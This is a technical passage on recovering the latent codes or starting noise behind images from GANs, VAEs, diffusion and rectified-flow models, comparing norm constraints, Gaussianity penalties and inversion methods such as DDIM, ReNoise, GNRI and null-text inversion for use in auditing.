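The search need not drift when the generator itself made the target picture, because a code of ordinary size fits that picture exactly. This is mainly why Lipton and Tripathi could recover 98 per cent of their codes without any clipping. Suppose the true code has a coordinate of 0.8 along the weak direction in the linear example. Starting from zero, the search finds an error of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and removing it moves the coordinate to 0.8 and no further. A photograph outside the generator's range can leave an error of any size along that direction.

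Plumerault and colleagues mostly worked with photographs and generated pictures in which they had shifted or enlarged the object. A shift may put a dog where no dog appeared in the training photographs, and the generator may be unable to draw it there. A shift to the right also leaves an empty strip on the left. They exclude this strip from the loss, so nothing in the loss keeps that part of the picture realistic.

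Lipton and Tripathi used a uniform prior, so their success is also weak evidence on whether a search stays near a Gaussian shell. Egan and colleagues used a Gaussian prior and had a lower recovery rate. Drift could be part of the reason, but the distance between a true and a recovered code isn't enough to tell whether the recovered one was too long or simply wrong.

StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, provides more direct measurements. It fixes the length of z, so z can't drift outwards. But a small network first converts z into a style vector w of 512 numbers, and most inversion methods search for w, which has no fixed length. Many allow a separate w at each scale of the picture, 18 in the face model. This extra freedom takes the search well beyond anything the model does in normal use. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (Wulff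 and Torralba, 2020) reports that a StyleGAN trained on faces can draw a car when each scale has its own vector. Codes halfway between the car and a face produce mostly noise.

A simple transformation brings the distribution of style vectors close to a standard Gaussian. In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) used such a transformation to track how far a code moved from the centre during a search. Without a penalty on this distance, its square became "arbitrarily large" while the reconstruction improved by what they call a negligible amount. Adding a penalty kept the distance small. They attribute the drift to parts of photographs that the GAN does not model. For a face with a nose ring, the search without a penalty produced an artifact that did not appear with the penalty.

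Their averages over 120 photographs suggest that the gain in fit isn't always negligible. Compared with no penalty, the lightest one lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.45 decibels. The strength they recommend lowered it by 2 decibels, or nearly 60 per cent more squared error. In their user study, people preferred the reconstructions made without a penalty in 61 per cent of comparisons. When the codes were edited to change the person's age, people preferred the result from the penalised code in 80 per cent. A drifted code can thus reproduce its target convincingly and still give poor results when edited, so a realistic reconstruction doesn't prove that the model would be likely to sample the code.

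Wulff and Torralba ran the comparison on 20 real and 20 generated pictures per category. Their penalty also grows with distance from the centre. The table gives their results for faces, with image error measured by LPIPS.

| Target | Image error without penalty | Image error with penalty | Distance from true code without penalty | Distance from true code with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces, separate style vectors | 0.15 | 0.20 | unknown | unknown |
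| Generated faces, single style vector | 0.07 | 0.05 | 18.00 | 3.10 |
| Generated faces, separate style vectors | 0.06 | 0.05 | 227.65 | 31.02 |

The search fits real faces better without a penalty, as the linear example predicts. For generated faces, the penalty improves the fit and brings the code much closer to the true one, so the search can drift even when the target is generated. A suitable code exists in that case, but the remaining image error shows that these searches had not reached it. They ran for 1,000 steps with a single style vector and 10,000 with separate ones, compared with Lipton and Tripathi's 100,000. They also added random noise to the code in the early stages, and the loss would hardly have corrected the resulting errors along weak directions. The penalty pulls the code towards the centre, and it removed most of the distance to the true code, so much of that distance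 was probably outward drift.

Even with the right norm, a search can drift far from the true code along weak directions, which barely change the picture. *Diamond in the rough* (Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues, 2021) inverted faces made by PGAN, an earlier face generator, with a penalty that kept each code's norm near √d. The recovered pictures were nearly identical to the originals, but the recovered codes were on average 25 units from the true ones. If the codes had PGAN's usual 512 numbers, two unrelated codes would be only about 32 units apart. Moving the true code 25 units in random directions gave very different faces, so the search had found one of the few weak directions.

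## Constraining the norm of the latent code

Four common ways to stop a search from drifting towards codes with large norms are to penalise the squared norm, confine the code to a ball, confine it to a sphere, or penalise each norm according to how rarely it occurs under the prior. They differ mainly in how they treat codes whose norms are too small.

### Penalising the squared norm

With an L2 penalty, the search minimises

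ℓ(G(z), x) + β‖z‖²,

where the weight β sets the cost of a long code. The gradient of the penalty is 2βz, so the update becomes

z ← z − η(∇ℓ + 2βz).

Each step follows the gradient of the loss and also shrinks the code slightly towards zero. Creswell and Bharath used a penalty of this kind, as did Bora and colleagues. The penalty follows from the Gaussian density given earlier. If the generator's errors were also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, the most probable code would be the one that minimises squared error plus σ²‖z‖². Setting the penalty weight β to 0.01 therefore assumes errors of about 0.1.

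In the linear example of the previous section, the search needed a coordinate of 20 to remove an error of 1, because the direction changed the output by only 0.05 per unit. With the penalty, it instead minimises

(1 − 0.05a)² + βa²

over the coordinate a. The minimum is at a = 0.05/(0.0025 + β). With β = 0.01, this cuts the coordinate from 20 to 4 and leaves an error of 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8.

| β | Coordinate | Remaining error |
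|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 14.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.0025 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

No value of β gives both a good fit and a plausible code. Even a coordinate of 4 is rare, since a Gaussian number is that far from zero only about once in 16,000 draws. Reducing the coordinate to an ordinary size leaves about 95 per cent of the error in place.

Plumerault and colleagues decided against an L2 penalty because its weight, β, is hard to choose, partly because the same β affects strong and weak directions very differently. If the target is a generated picture and moving one unit along a direction changes the output by s, the search recovers only a fraction s²/(s² + β) of the true coordinate. With β = 0.01, this is 99 per cent for s = 1, 50 per cent for s = 0.1 and 20 per cent for s = 0.05. Since real generators have many weak directions, the recovered code tends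 to be too short. For example, if 100 of a code's 128 coordinates had s = 0.05 and the other 28 had s = 1, the search would recover a code of norm about 5.6 when the true norm was 11.3.

### Keeping the code in a ball or on a sphere

Plumerault and colleagues instead require ‖z‖ ≤ √d, which keeps the code inside a ball. The usual way to enforce such a limit is to take an ordinary step and then rescale the code if it has left the ball:

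z′ = z − η∇ℓ, then z ← z′ · min(1, √d/‖z′‖).

Constraining the code to a ball needs no penalty weight and doesn't affect the search until the code reaches the boundary. The ball excludes nearly half of all random codes, but most of these are only slightly too long, so rescaling barely changes them.

The sphere is stricter. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, turn a tiny photograph of a face into a large, sharp one by searching for a generated face that matches the photograph when shrunk. Because an L2 penalty pulls codes off the typical shell, they replace the Gaussian prior with a uniform distribution on the sphere of radius √d and rescale after every step:

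z ← √d · z′/‖z′‖.

Each PULSE search starts from a random point on the sphere and takes 100 steps, or about five seconds. Forty raters gave the resulting faces an average of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs and 2.92 for the best competing method. But the competing methods differ from PULSE in much more than the constraint, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the sphere contributed.

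A search can also move along the sphere directly. If u is the code's direction and v is a unit vector at right angles to it, the update

u ← cos(α)u + sin(α)v

turns the code through an angle α without changing its norm. In a gradient search, v would be the downhill direction with any component along u removed.

The ball and the sphere only partly prevent the drift in the linear example, because they limit the norm of the whole code but not the size of each coordinate separately. Suppose the code has 128 coordinates. 27 must keep typical values to preserve the rest of the picture, 100 have no visible effect, and the remaining one is the weak coordinate. The search can shrink the 100 almost to zero and let the weak coordinate grow to √(128 − 27), or about 10. The error then falls to 0.5, while the norm is still exactly √128.

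### Codes that are too short

The ball admits every short code, including the origin. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, use a prior that penalises short codes as well as long ones. Under a standard Gaussian, the density of the norm r is proportional to r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2), which is called the chi density. The factor r^(d−1) is the growth in surface area described earlier. Taking the negative logarithm gives the penalty

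‖z‖²/2 − (d − 1) log ‖z‖.

Its derivative with respect to the norm is ‖z‖ − (d − 1)/‖z‖, so it is smallest at √(d − 1). With a weight λ, the update is

z ← z − η[∇ℓ + λ(1 − (d − 1)/‖z‖²)z].

The penalty pulls the code inwards if its norm is above √(d − 1) and pushes it outwards if it is below. The table compares the four constraints for a code of 128 numbers, with the L2 penalty written as ‖z‖²/2 so that both penalties are in nats.

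| Norm of code | L2 penalty | Ball | Sphere | Chi penalty above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | No change | Lengthened to 11.3 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 32.0 | No change | Lengthened to 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 11.3 | 64.0 | No change | No change | 0.0 |
| 15 | 112.5 | Shortened to 11.3 | Shortened to 11.3 | 12.7 |

Samuel and colleagues varied the norm of the starting noise in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, while keeping the noise's direction fixed. This noise has 16,384 numbers and a typical norm of 128. Image quality fell as the norm moved further above or below 128.

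They also averaged the recovered noise of 3 to 25 photographs of the same kind of object. Averaging shortens codes, because the mean of k independent codes has a norm of about √(d/k). A classifier recognised the intended object in none of the images generated from these averages. Rescaling the averages to the right norm raised its accuracy to 28 per cent, and averaging with a method based on the chi density raised it to 67 per cent. Constraining codes to a ball would have allowed the averages that gave no recognisable objects, so that constraint is too permissive for this model.

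It is less clear how often a gradient search would end at such a short code. The search usually starts near the shell, and an unusual target tends to push it outwards, where the ball constraint stops it. Some networks' outputs also barely change with the code's length, as Meral and colleagues found for the image decoders described earlier.

*CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) compares a shell with a ball more directly. The system being explained estimates how hard each part of a map from the video game Warcraft is to cross, then picks the easiest route. To explain a choice, the method searches a VAE's 64-dimensional latent space for a similar map on which a given alternative route would be best. The shell penalty is β(‖z‖ − C)², where C is the average norm under the prior, here about 8, and the ball penalty is β‖z‖². Near its minimum, the shell penalty has almost the same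 shape as the chi penalty. Over 40 tasks, raising β hardly changed the final loss with the shell but increased it steeply with the ball.

This is weaker evidence for the shell than it appears, because each loss includes its own penalty. With β = 10, the penalty on a code of typical norm is about 640 for the ball and about 5 for the shell, so the loss would rise faster with the ball even if both searches found the same map. The ball in this test is also an L2 penalty, which pulls every code inwards, whereas a strict ball doesn't affect codes inside it. In another test, Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues passed the maps they had found through a VAE and measured how well it reproduced them, which is a common way to detect outliers. Increasing the weight of the shell penalty made the maps less unusual by this measure. That supports using a shell over no constraint, but the test didn't compare the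 shell with a ball.

### Sphere-restricted search in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on this problem comes from latent-space optimisation, which searches for a code whose output scores highly on some measure, such as the quality of a protein design. The search has no target output to reproduce, but it can still drift to codes that the model handles badly.

*SABLE* (Bodin, Kreusser and colleagues, 2026) restricts codes to a sphere of radius √D by writing each one as √D · s, where s has length 1 and D is the number of dimensions. The paper cites recent studies which found that staying on this sphere keeps the search where the decoder works well and narrows the range of outputs only slightly. The sphere also suits the paper's search method, which fits a linear model to the scores seen so far. In ordinary space, a linear model's predicted score keeps rising in one direction, so the search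 tends to go to the boundary of the permitted region. The sphere avoids this because all its points are equally far from the origin.

Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026), in *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, found a more limited benefit. They searched the 256-dimensional latent space of a VAE for molecules, with only 30 evaluations per search. They compared candidates from a shell with those from a box that covered the 1st to 99th percentile of each coordinate. When the method picked the most promising of 2,048 random candidates, the shell did better on 9 of 11 tasks. When a gradient-based optimiser picked the candidate, the shell had no advantage. The difference may arise because random points in such a box usually have too large a norm, by about a third if each coordinate is roughly bell-shaped, and a gradient-based optimiser isn't limited to random points. Inversion also uses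 gradients, so results from random candidates may overstate how much a sphere would help it.

Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, preserve more than the norm. They start from K ordinary codes, put them in the columns of a matrix Z, and search only over combinations

z = Zw, with ‖w‖ = 1.

For any weights chosen independently of the starting codes, the result is an exact standard Gaussian sample. The search chooses weights that depend on the codes, but a small K limits how extreme the resulting code can be. No entry of z can exceed the length of the corresponding row of Z, which is typically about √K, or 3 for nine codes. A small K also limits inversion, because nine codes span only a tiny part of the latent space and the combination that best matches a given picture may still be a poor match. The method is therefore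 better suited to finding outputs with some property than to tracing a particular output.

### When √d is the wrong radius

The radius √d is suited to codes drawn from a standard Gaussian. Lipton and Tripathi's GAN instead used codes of 100 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The square of such a number averages 1/3, so the typical norm is √(100/3), or about 5.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. A code in this range can have a norm of √100 = 10 only if every number is exactly −1 or 1, so rescaling codes to the sphere of radius √d would almost always push some numbers out of range. A limit on each component, such as the stochastic clipping described earlier, is more suitable.

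StyleGAN's style vectors follow no simple distribution. When Menon and colleagues searched StyleGAN's original codes on their sphere, they couldn't find faces that matched the small photographs. They obtained better results with 18 separate style vectors, which in normal use are all identical. To constrain these, they used an invertible transformation that maps ordinary style vectors back to a sphere. It consists of a single linear layer followed by a leaky ReLU, a function that scales down negative numbers. They kept each transformed vector on the sphere and added the penalty

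Σ θ(vᵢ, vⱼ)², taken over all pairs i < j,

where θ is the angle between two vectors, to keep the 18 similar.

The codes of an autoencoder, which compresses pictures and restores them, can have another radius. Many current image generators work in such a compressed space, with a short vector for each position in the picture. Meral and colleagues measured these vectors on 2,048 photographs and found that their raw norms are much larger than √d, but image generators rescale the vectors before training on them.

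| Autoencoder | Numbers per vector | Mean raw norm | Mean norm after rescaling | As a multiple of √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 32 | 9.43 | 5.33 | 0.94 |
| VA-VAE | 32 | 19.85 | 5.38 | 0.95 |
| REPA-E FLUX.1 | 16 | 9.13 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

For REPA-E FLUX.1, a sphere of radius √d would make every vector almost three times too long. Meral and colleagues do move all the vectors to radius √d, but they then retrain the decoder to accept them. An auditor can't do this without changing the model under examination and should use the measured radius instead. (These figures describe compressed pictures. The noise from which a diffusion model starts is still a standard Gaussian, so √d is correct for it.)

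Even within one model, the radius can depend on how the software uses the encoder. In the VAE studied by Průšek and colleagues, the encoder's mean vectors have an average norm of 7.98, about half the 16 expected under the prior. During training, a VAE adds random noise to these means before decoding them. If the noisy codes match the prior, their squared norm is about 256, with about 64 coming from the means and 192 from the noise. A radius of 8 is therefore right for a system that decodes the means directly, while a radius of 16 is right for one that adds the noise or samples from the prior.

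The radius is easy to measure if the auditor can run the software that draws or encodes the codes. The auditor collects a few thousand codes at the point where they enter the generator, after any rescaling, and records the mean and spread of their norms. The mean gives the radius of a sphere, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give reasonable limits for a shell. For the molecular VAE, these percentiles were 6.81 and 9.14. If the code consists of many vectors, the auditor should measure the norm of each vector as well as that of the whole code. Otherwise, a search could make some vectors far too long and others far too short while the overall norm stayed normal.

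### Codes with the right norm and the wrong pattern

A code with the right norm may still point in a direction that the generator decodes poorly. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, trained a VAE with 128 latent dimensions on handwritten digits. Random codes from its prior have norms near √128 but decoded to meaningless images. Ascarate and colleagues attribute this to the vast size of the sphere with that radius, where the training examples are too sparse for the decoder to learn what lies between them. A norm constraint can help an auditor judge whether the model would sample a code, but not whether that code would decode to a good image.

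A norm constraint can also accept codes that the model would never sample. Subtracting any photograph's mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes the squares of its d values average exactly 1, so its norm is √d. The normalized photograph therefore satisfies the constraint, even though its entries form an obvious picture instead of random noise.

Gradient searches do exploit this loophole. StyleGAN takes style vectors and 18 maps of random noise, which it uses for fine detail such as the arrangement of hairs. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) describes searches that adjust both the style vector and the noise maps to match a photograph. When the only constraint was that each map have mean 0 and variance 1, the search stored part of the photograph in the noise maps. The reconstruction may look excellent even if the generator's usual inputs could not have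 produced it.

Menon and colleagues had similar trouble with the original StyleGAN. When they let the search adjust all the noise maps freely, the maps left their typical shell and the faces became unrealistic. A Gaussian penalty drew the maps towards zero, where StyleGAN produces smooth faces without fine detail. In the end, they adjusted only the first five to seven maps and kept the rest at their random starting values.

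StyleGAN2, the successor introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, came with a penalty on correlations between neighbouring entries. *Spatial Latent Representations in Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Generation* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. Multiply each entry of a noise map by its neighbour to one side, average the products over the map, and square the average.
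2. Do the same with vertical neighbours, and add both results to the loss.
3. Average the map over blocks of 2 by 2 entries to halve its resolution.
4. Repeat from step 1 as long as the map is at least 8 by 8.

After each update, the search also resets the mean and variance of every map.

In random noise, neighbours are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the products of neighbouring values nearly cancel when averaged. For a map of 64 by 64 entries, the square of this average is typically about 1/4,096. In a smooth picture, neighbours are almost equal and the average is close to 1. StyleGAN2 multiplies the penalty by 100,000, so at full resolution the penalty in each direction is about 24 for noise and nearly 100,000 for a smooth picture. The lower resolutions help detect faint, broad patterns, because averaging reduces the noise but preserves the pattern. If such a pattern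 accounts for 10 per cent of a map's variance, its share rises to about 31 per cent after one round of averaging and 64 per cent after two.

Diffusion models have the same problem. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the noise to increase a reward, such as an estimate of how attractive the image is. The paper proves that small enough steps never lower the average reward if the reward varies smoothly with the noise. But the theorem doesn't guarantee realistic images, and some optimised images had high rewards but were unlike what the model normally produces. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues add a penalty for improbable noise, based on high-dimensional statistics.

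*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) combines two kinds of test. The first compares the moments of the code's entries (the averages of their powers) with those of a standard Gaussian, whose first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. A norm constraint controls only the second moment, which equals ‖z‖²/d. Moments don't depend on the order of the entries, so the second test examines the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in the Fourier transform. In independent Gaussian noise, every frequency has the same expected power, and the actual values vary around it according to a chi-square distribution.

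The following table applies these tests to four invented codes. All four have a norm of √d and satisfy each of the norm constraints above exactly or very nearly.

| Code | Moments | Products of neighbours | Power spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of √d, all others 0 | Fails: the average fourth power is d | Passes | Fails: every frequency has identical power |
| Every entry 1 | Fails: the mean is 1 | Fails | Fails: all the power is at one frequency |
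| Entries alternate between 1 and −1 | Fails: the average fourth power is 1 | Fails | Fails: all the power is at one frequency |
| Smooth picture with bell-shaped pixel values | Passes | Fails | Fails: broad waves are too strong |

No set of tests can catch every pattern. If someone shuffled the pixels of the smooth picture in a fixed order, the result would probably pass all three tests, but anyone who knew the order could restore the picture. The tests are also less useful for short codes. The 128 numbers in a BigGAN code don't form a grid, so neighbouring entries aren't specially related, and with so few numbers the higher moments vary widely from one genuine sample to another.

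### Choosing a constraint

1. Find out how the software draws codes in normal use. If the prior is uniform, limit each component to its range and skip the steps about the norm.
2. Measure the norms of at least a thousand codes at the point where they enter the generator. If the spread is a large fraction of the mean, as with Gaussian codes of only two or three numbers, an L2 penalty is adequate.
3. For longer Gaussian codes, start with the sphere, which has no weight to tune. If the aim is to recover the exact code, finish with a chi or shell penalty, because a true code's norm usually differs from √d by a few tenths.
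4. If the code has several parts, such as 18 style vectors or a grid of short vectors, constrain each part and check that the parts fit together as they do in normal use.
5. If the entries form a grid, add a penalty on neighbouring products or on the power spectrum. For any code, compare the largest entry with the largest entries of random samples.
6. Tune any weights on generated pictures whose codes are known. Choose the weights that bring the recovered codes closest to the true ones, even if other weights give a lower reconstruction loss.
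7. Run the search on the real target with and without the constraint, and report both losses. If only the unconstrained search reproduces some detail, that detail may depend on a code the model would almost never sample.

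## Inverting diffusion models

A GAN makes a picture in a single pass through its network, whereas a diffusion model runs its network dozens of times. In Stable Diffusion, an autoencoder first compresses each training picture into a grid z₀ of 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, numbers. Training then mixes the grid with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = √α_t z₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε.

Here α_t falls from 1 for the clean picture to almost 0 at the last step, T. The network receives the noisy grid z_t, the step number and a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with the noise z_T, removes the predicted noise in steps, typically 50, and decodes the resulting z₀ into pixels.

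Each update of gradient descent on z_T passes forwards and backwards through all 50 steps, so 1,000 updates would take 100,000 network passes. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, consider simple optimisation too computationally demanding for current models. Most methods instead retrace the process one step at a time, from the clean image back to the noise.

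### DDIM inversion

The rule that computes each latent z_{t−1} from the previous one, z_t, is the sampler. DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models) is a common sampler that adds no randomness of its own. It uses the network's noise prediction, ε̂(z_t), to estimate the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions for the next step:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂(z_t)) / √α_t

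z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) ε̂(z_t).

Substituting the first line into the second and solving for z_t gives the relation that Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *TINA+*:

z_t = A_t z_{t−1} + B_t ε̂(z_t),

where A_t = √(α_t/α_{t−1}) and B_t = √(1 − α_t) − A_t √(1 − α_{t−1}).

This is exact, but the right-hand side contains the noise prediction at z_t, which is the unknown. DDIM inversion substitutes the prediction at the latent it already has:

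z_t ≈ A_t z_{t−1} + B_t ε̂(z_{t−1}).

Applying this from z₀ to z_T takes one network run per step, so it takes about as long as generating the picture. According to *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Samuel, Meiri and colleagues, 2023), the error at each step depends on the distance between the two latents and on how sensitive the noise prediction is to its input.

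To see how the errors build up, suppose a toy sampler removes a quarter of a single number at each of four steps, multiplying it by 0.75 each time. Approximate inversion adds back a quarter of the smaller number, which multiplies it by 1.25 instead of the correct 1.33. Inverting and regenerating one step therefore returns 0.75 × 1.25, or 94 per cent, of the original value, and four steps return only 77 per cent. Ten steps that each remove a tenth would return 90 per cent, and fifty that each remove a fiftieth would return 98 per cent. Models that generate a picture in a few large steps are therefore the hardest to invert this way.

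### Solving each step more accurately

Fixed-point methods put the first estimate of z_t back into the exact relation to get a better one, and repeat. In the four-step toy example, if z_{t−1} is 1, the correct z_t is 1.333. The successive estimates are 1.25, 1.313, 1.328 and 1.332, and each repetition cuts the error to a quarter.

In *ReNoise*, Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) derive the general condition for this to work. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error by at most B_t times the fastest rate at which the noise prediction changes with its input, so the estimates converge if this factor is below 1. They estimated the factor for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and found that it stayed below 1. Because the estimates approach the solution unevenly, ReNoise averages the last few.

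The table compares ways of using 100 network runs to invert and regenerate a photograph. It gives the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for each over 3,865 photographs.

| Inversion steps | Generation steps | Extra rounds per inversion step | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 26.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 2 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 3 | 29.9 |
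| 10 | 10 | 8 | 28.2 |

Refining 20 large steps gave less than half the squared error of taking 50 small ones. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion, ReNoise with one extra round took 13 seconds per picture, compared with 9 for plain DDIM inversion.

Newton's method can converge faster because it uses the slope of the error to predict where the error will reach zero. The full version would have to invert a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 derivatives at every step. Samuel and colleagues avoid this by adding up the absolute errors of all the components, which leaves a single number to reduce and only 16,384 derivatives. Their first version quickly satisfied the exact relation but reconstructed pictures poorly. The relation can have several solutions, and the method was jumping to ones unlike the latents the model had trained on. They therefore added a prior term and minimised

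‖z_t − f(z_t)‖₁ + λG(z_t).

Here f(z_t) is the right-hand side of the exact relation, and G grows with the distance between z_t and the value expected from adding noise to z_{t−1}. Like the norm penalties in the previous section, G keeps the search near plausible latents. Reconstruction was best at λ = 0.1 and poor without G.

Samuel and colleagues tested the method, called GNRI, on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL, using four steps. The accuracy figures below come from captioned photographs in the COCO collection, and the times from a set of pictures for testing image editing.

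| Method | Approach | PSNR (decibels) | Network evaluations | Seconds to invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNoise | Fixed-point rounds with averaging | 18.1 | 36 | 5.41 |
| ExactDPM | Gradient descent at each step | 20.0 | 40 | 15.11 |
| TurboEdit | Trained encoder, applied repeatedly | 22 | 8 | 0.98 |
| GNRI | Newton steps with a prior term | 23.9 | 6 | 0.52 |

The evaluation count somewhat understates GNRI's computation, because each Newton step also requires derivatives. Garibi and colleagues report 22.1 decibels for ReNoise on the same model with a different sampler, so differences in settings may explain much of the accuracy gap.

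### Guidance and null-text inversion

Text-to-image software usually strengthens the effect of the prompt by running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It combines the two predictions as

ε̂ = ε̂_empty + w(ε̂_prompt − ε̂_empty),

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, only the prediction for the prompt remains. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) describes a scale well above 1 as crucial for high-quality edits, but *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that large scales often lead to poor reconstructions. At w = 7.5, for example, the formula takes 7.5 times one prediction minus 6.5 times the other. If a small error in z_t raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, the combined prediction changes by 0.14.

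Null-text inversion was an early remedy. *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. Run DDIM inversion with w = 1 and record the latent at every step.
2. Start generating from the recovered z_T with the larger scale.
3. At each step, adjust the vectors that represent the empty prompt until the result is close to the recorded latent. Save a separate set of vectors for each step.

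Garibi and colleagues found that this method takes 3 minutes per picture and reconstructs pictures about as well as ReNoise. Samuel and colleagues counted nearly 3 million numbers in the vectors it saves over 50 steps, about 180 times as many as in the starting noise. Relying on these vectors is acceptable for photo editing but a serious drawback in an audit. Ordinary users don't supply them, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model would produce the picture from the recovered noise and a normal prompt.

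*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids the optimisation by using the picture's prompt in place of the empty one. The two predictions are then identical, and w drops out of the formula. The paper claims reconstructions as good as null-text inversion's. Garibi and colleagues point out that the method is essentially plain DDIM inversion and has the same limitations. *SimInversion* (2024) keeps the empty prompt and changes the scale used to invert and reconstruct the original picture. Its analysis finds that a scale of 0.5, for instance, can give a smaller error than 1.

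All of these remedies were designed for photographs, which have no true guidance scale. If the model generated the image at w = 7.5, inverting it at w = 1 follows a different path from the one used in sampling and will generally end at the wrong starting noise, even if the reconstruction looks right.

### Samplers that run backwards exactly

Another approach is to change the sampler so that inversion needs no approximation. EDICT does this by keeping two copies of the latent, x and y. In simplified form, each step updates x using the noise prediction at y, then updates y using the prediction at the new x. To reverse the step, EDICT first undoes the change to y, which requires only the new x, then undoes the change to x, which requires only the recovered y.

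EDICT is slow. Samuel and colleagues report that even BDIA, a more efficient successor, takes about ten times as long as DDIM inversion. More importantly for an auditor, the inverse is exact only for images generated with the modified sampler. Ordinary DDIM does not produce the second copy of the latent that EDICT relies on, so EDICT will not exactly recover the starting noise of a picture a company generated that way. Reversible samplers are more useful to a company that wants to make its future outputs traceable.

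### Settings the auditor must know or guess

The picture depends on the prompt, guidance scale, sampler and number of steps as well as the starting noise, so different settings may produce the same picture from different noise. A good reconstruction doesn't confirm that the auditor guessed the settings correctly, because the auditor uses the same guess to recover the noise and to regenerate the picture from it.

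The prompt is the hardest to guess. Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion*, measured reconstruction with and without prompts for four methods on FLUX. Leaving out the prompt lowered PSNR by 0.1 to 1.4 decibels. They scored only the pictures, so the recovered noise could have changed much more than this modest loss suggests. Xiang and colleagues found larger problems when they inverted Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt, and the reconstructions lost details of the target. Rusanovsky and colleagues supplied a caption with every picture when they used ReNoise to examine models with erased concepts.

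A badly wrong prompt may be detectable because it can stop inversion from converging to a good solution. Samuel and colleagues ran GNRI on 118,000 captioned photographs, and it converged to a good solution for 95.4 per cent of them. They describe the rest as having incorrect captions, including one whose writer said they didn't know what the objects were. This doesn't show that every wrong caption causes a failure, so convergence is weak evidence that a prompt is right.

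Garibi and colleagues found that two samplers gave noticeably worse reconstructions when inversion used more steps than generation. The extra steps increased the latent's norm by more than the shorter generation process could reduce it.

An auditor who knows the prompt could try every combination of the other settings. Three samplers, four step counts and ten guidance scales make 120 combinations, which would take 26 minutes at 13 seconds each. The auditor could not try every prompt this way.

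### Random samplers and the image autoencoder

Some samplers add fresh noise at every step except the last:

z_{t−1} = φ_t z_t + ψ_t ε̂(z_t) + ρ_t ε_t.

When the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the same starting noise can lead to many different pictures. Over 50 steps, the sampler draws the starting noise and 49 further grids, 819,200 random numbers in all. The final latent z₀ has only 16,384 numbers, far too few to determine what the sampler drew.

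Edit-friendly DDPM inversion constructs a series of noises that reproduces the picture. It chooses a noisy version of the picture for each step, then solves the equation above for the ε_t that connects each version to the next. This is possible whatever the network predicts, so an auditor can learn very little about the model from the reconstruction, and nothing about which noises the sampler actually drew. Garibi and colleagues instead adjust ε_t only slightly, to correct part of the error while keeping the noise close to its normal distribution. If the company recorded how it initialised its random-number generator, an auditor with the same software could reproduce all of the noise without inversion.

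The autoencoder loses information even when the sampler is deterministic. An auditor must estimate z₀ by encoding the finished pixels, but encoding a decoded picture doesn't return exactly the original grid. In Samuel and colleagues' test on SDXL Turbo, edit-friendly inversion reached 26.1 decibels, which they describe as the maximum the autoencoder allows. This corresponds to a typical error of about 13 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The limit varies with the pictures and their resolution. For generated pictures, an auditor may be able to improve the estimate of z₀ by gradient descent through the decoder alone, without running the sampler.

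### Flow-matching models

Many newer image generators, including FLUX, use rectified flow, a form of flow matching. Training draws a straight line from a picture z₀ to a noise sample z₁ and teaches the network to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ from points along the line. A sampling step of size h is then:

z_{t−h} = z_t − h·v(z_t).

Inversion is difficult for the same reason as with DDIM. The velocity at z_t is unknown, so the simplest method substitutes v(z_{t−h}). This would be exact if the velocity stayed constant, but in practice the paths curve, partly because the network averages over many pairs of images and noise samples.

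*Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (Kim, Yoon and Hong, 2026) compared seven methods on FLUX.1-dev, each with 165 to 168 network evaluations per image.

| Method | Approach | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reversal | Velocity at the current point | 19.54 | 0.238 |
| RF-Solver | Higher-order approximation of the path | 21.31 | 0.200 |
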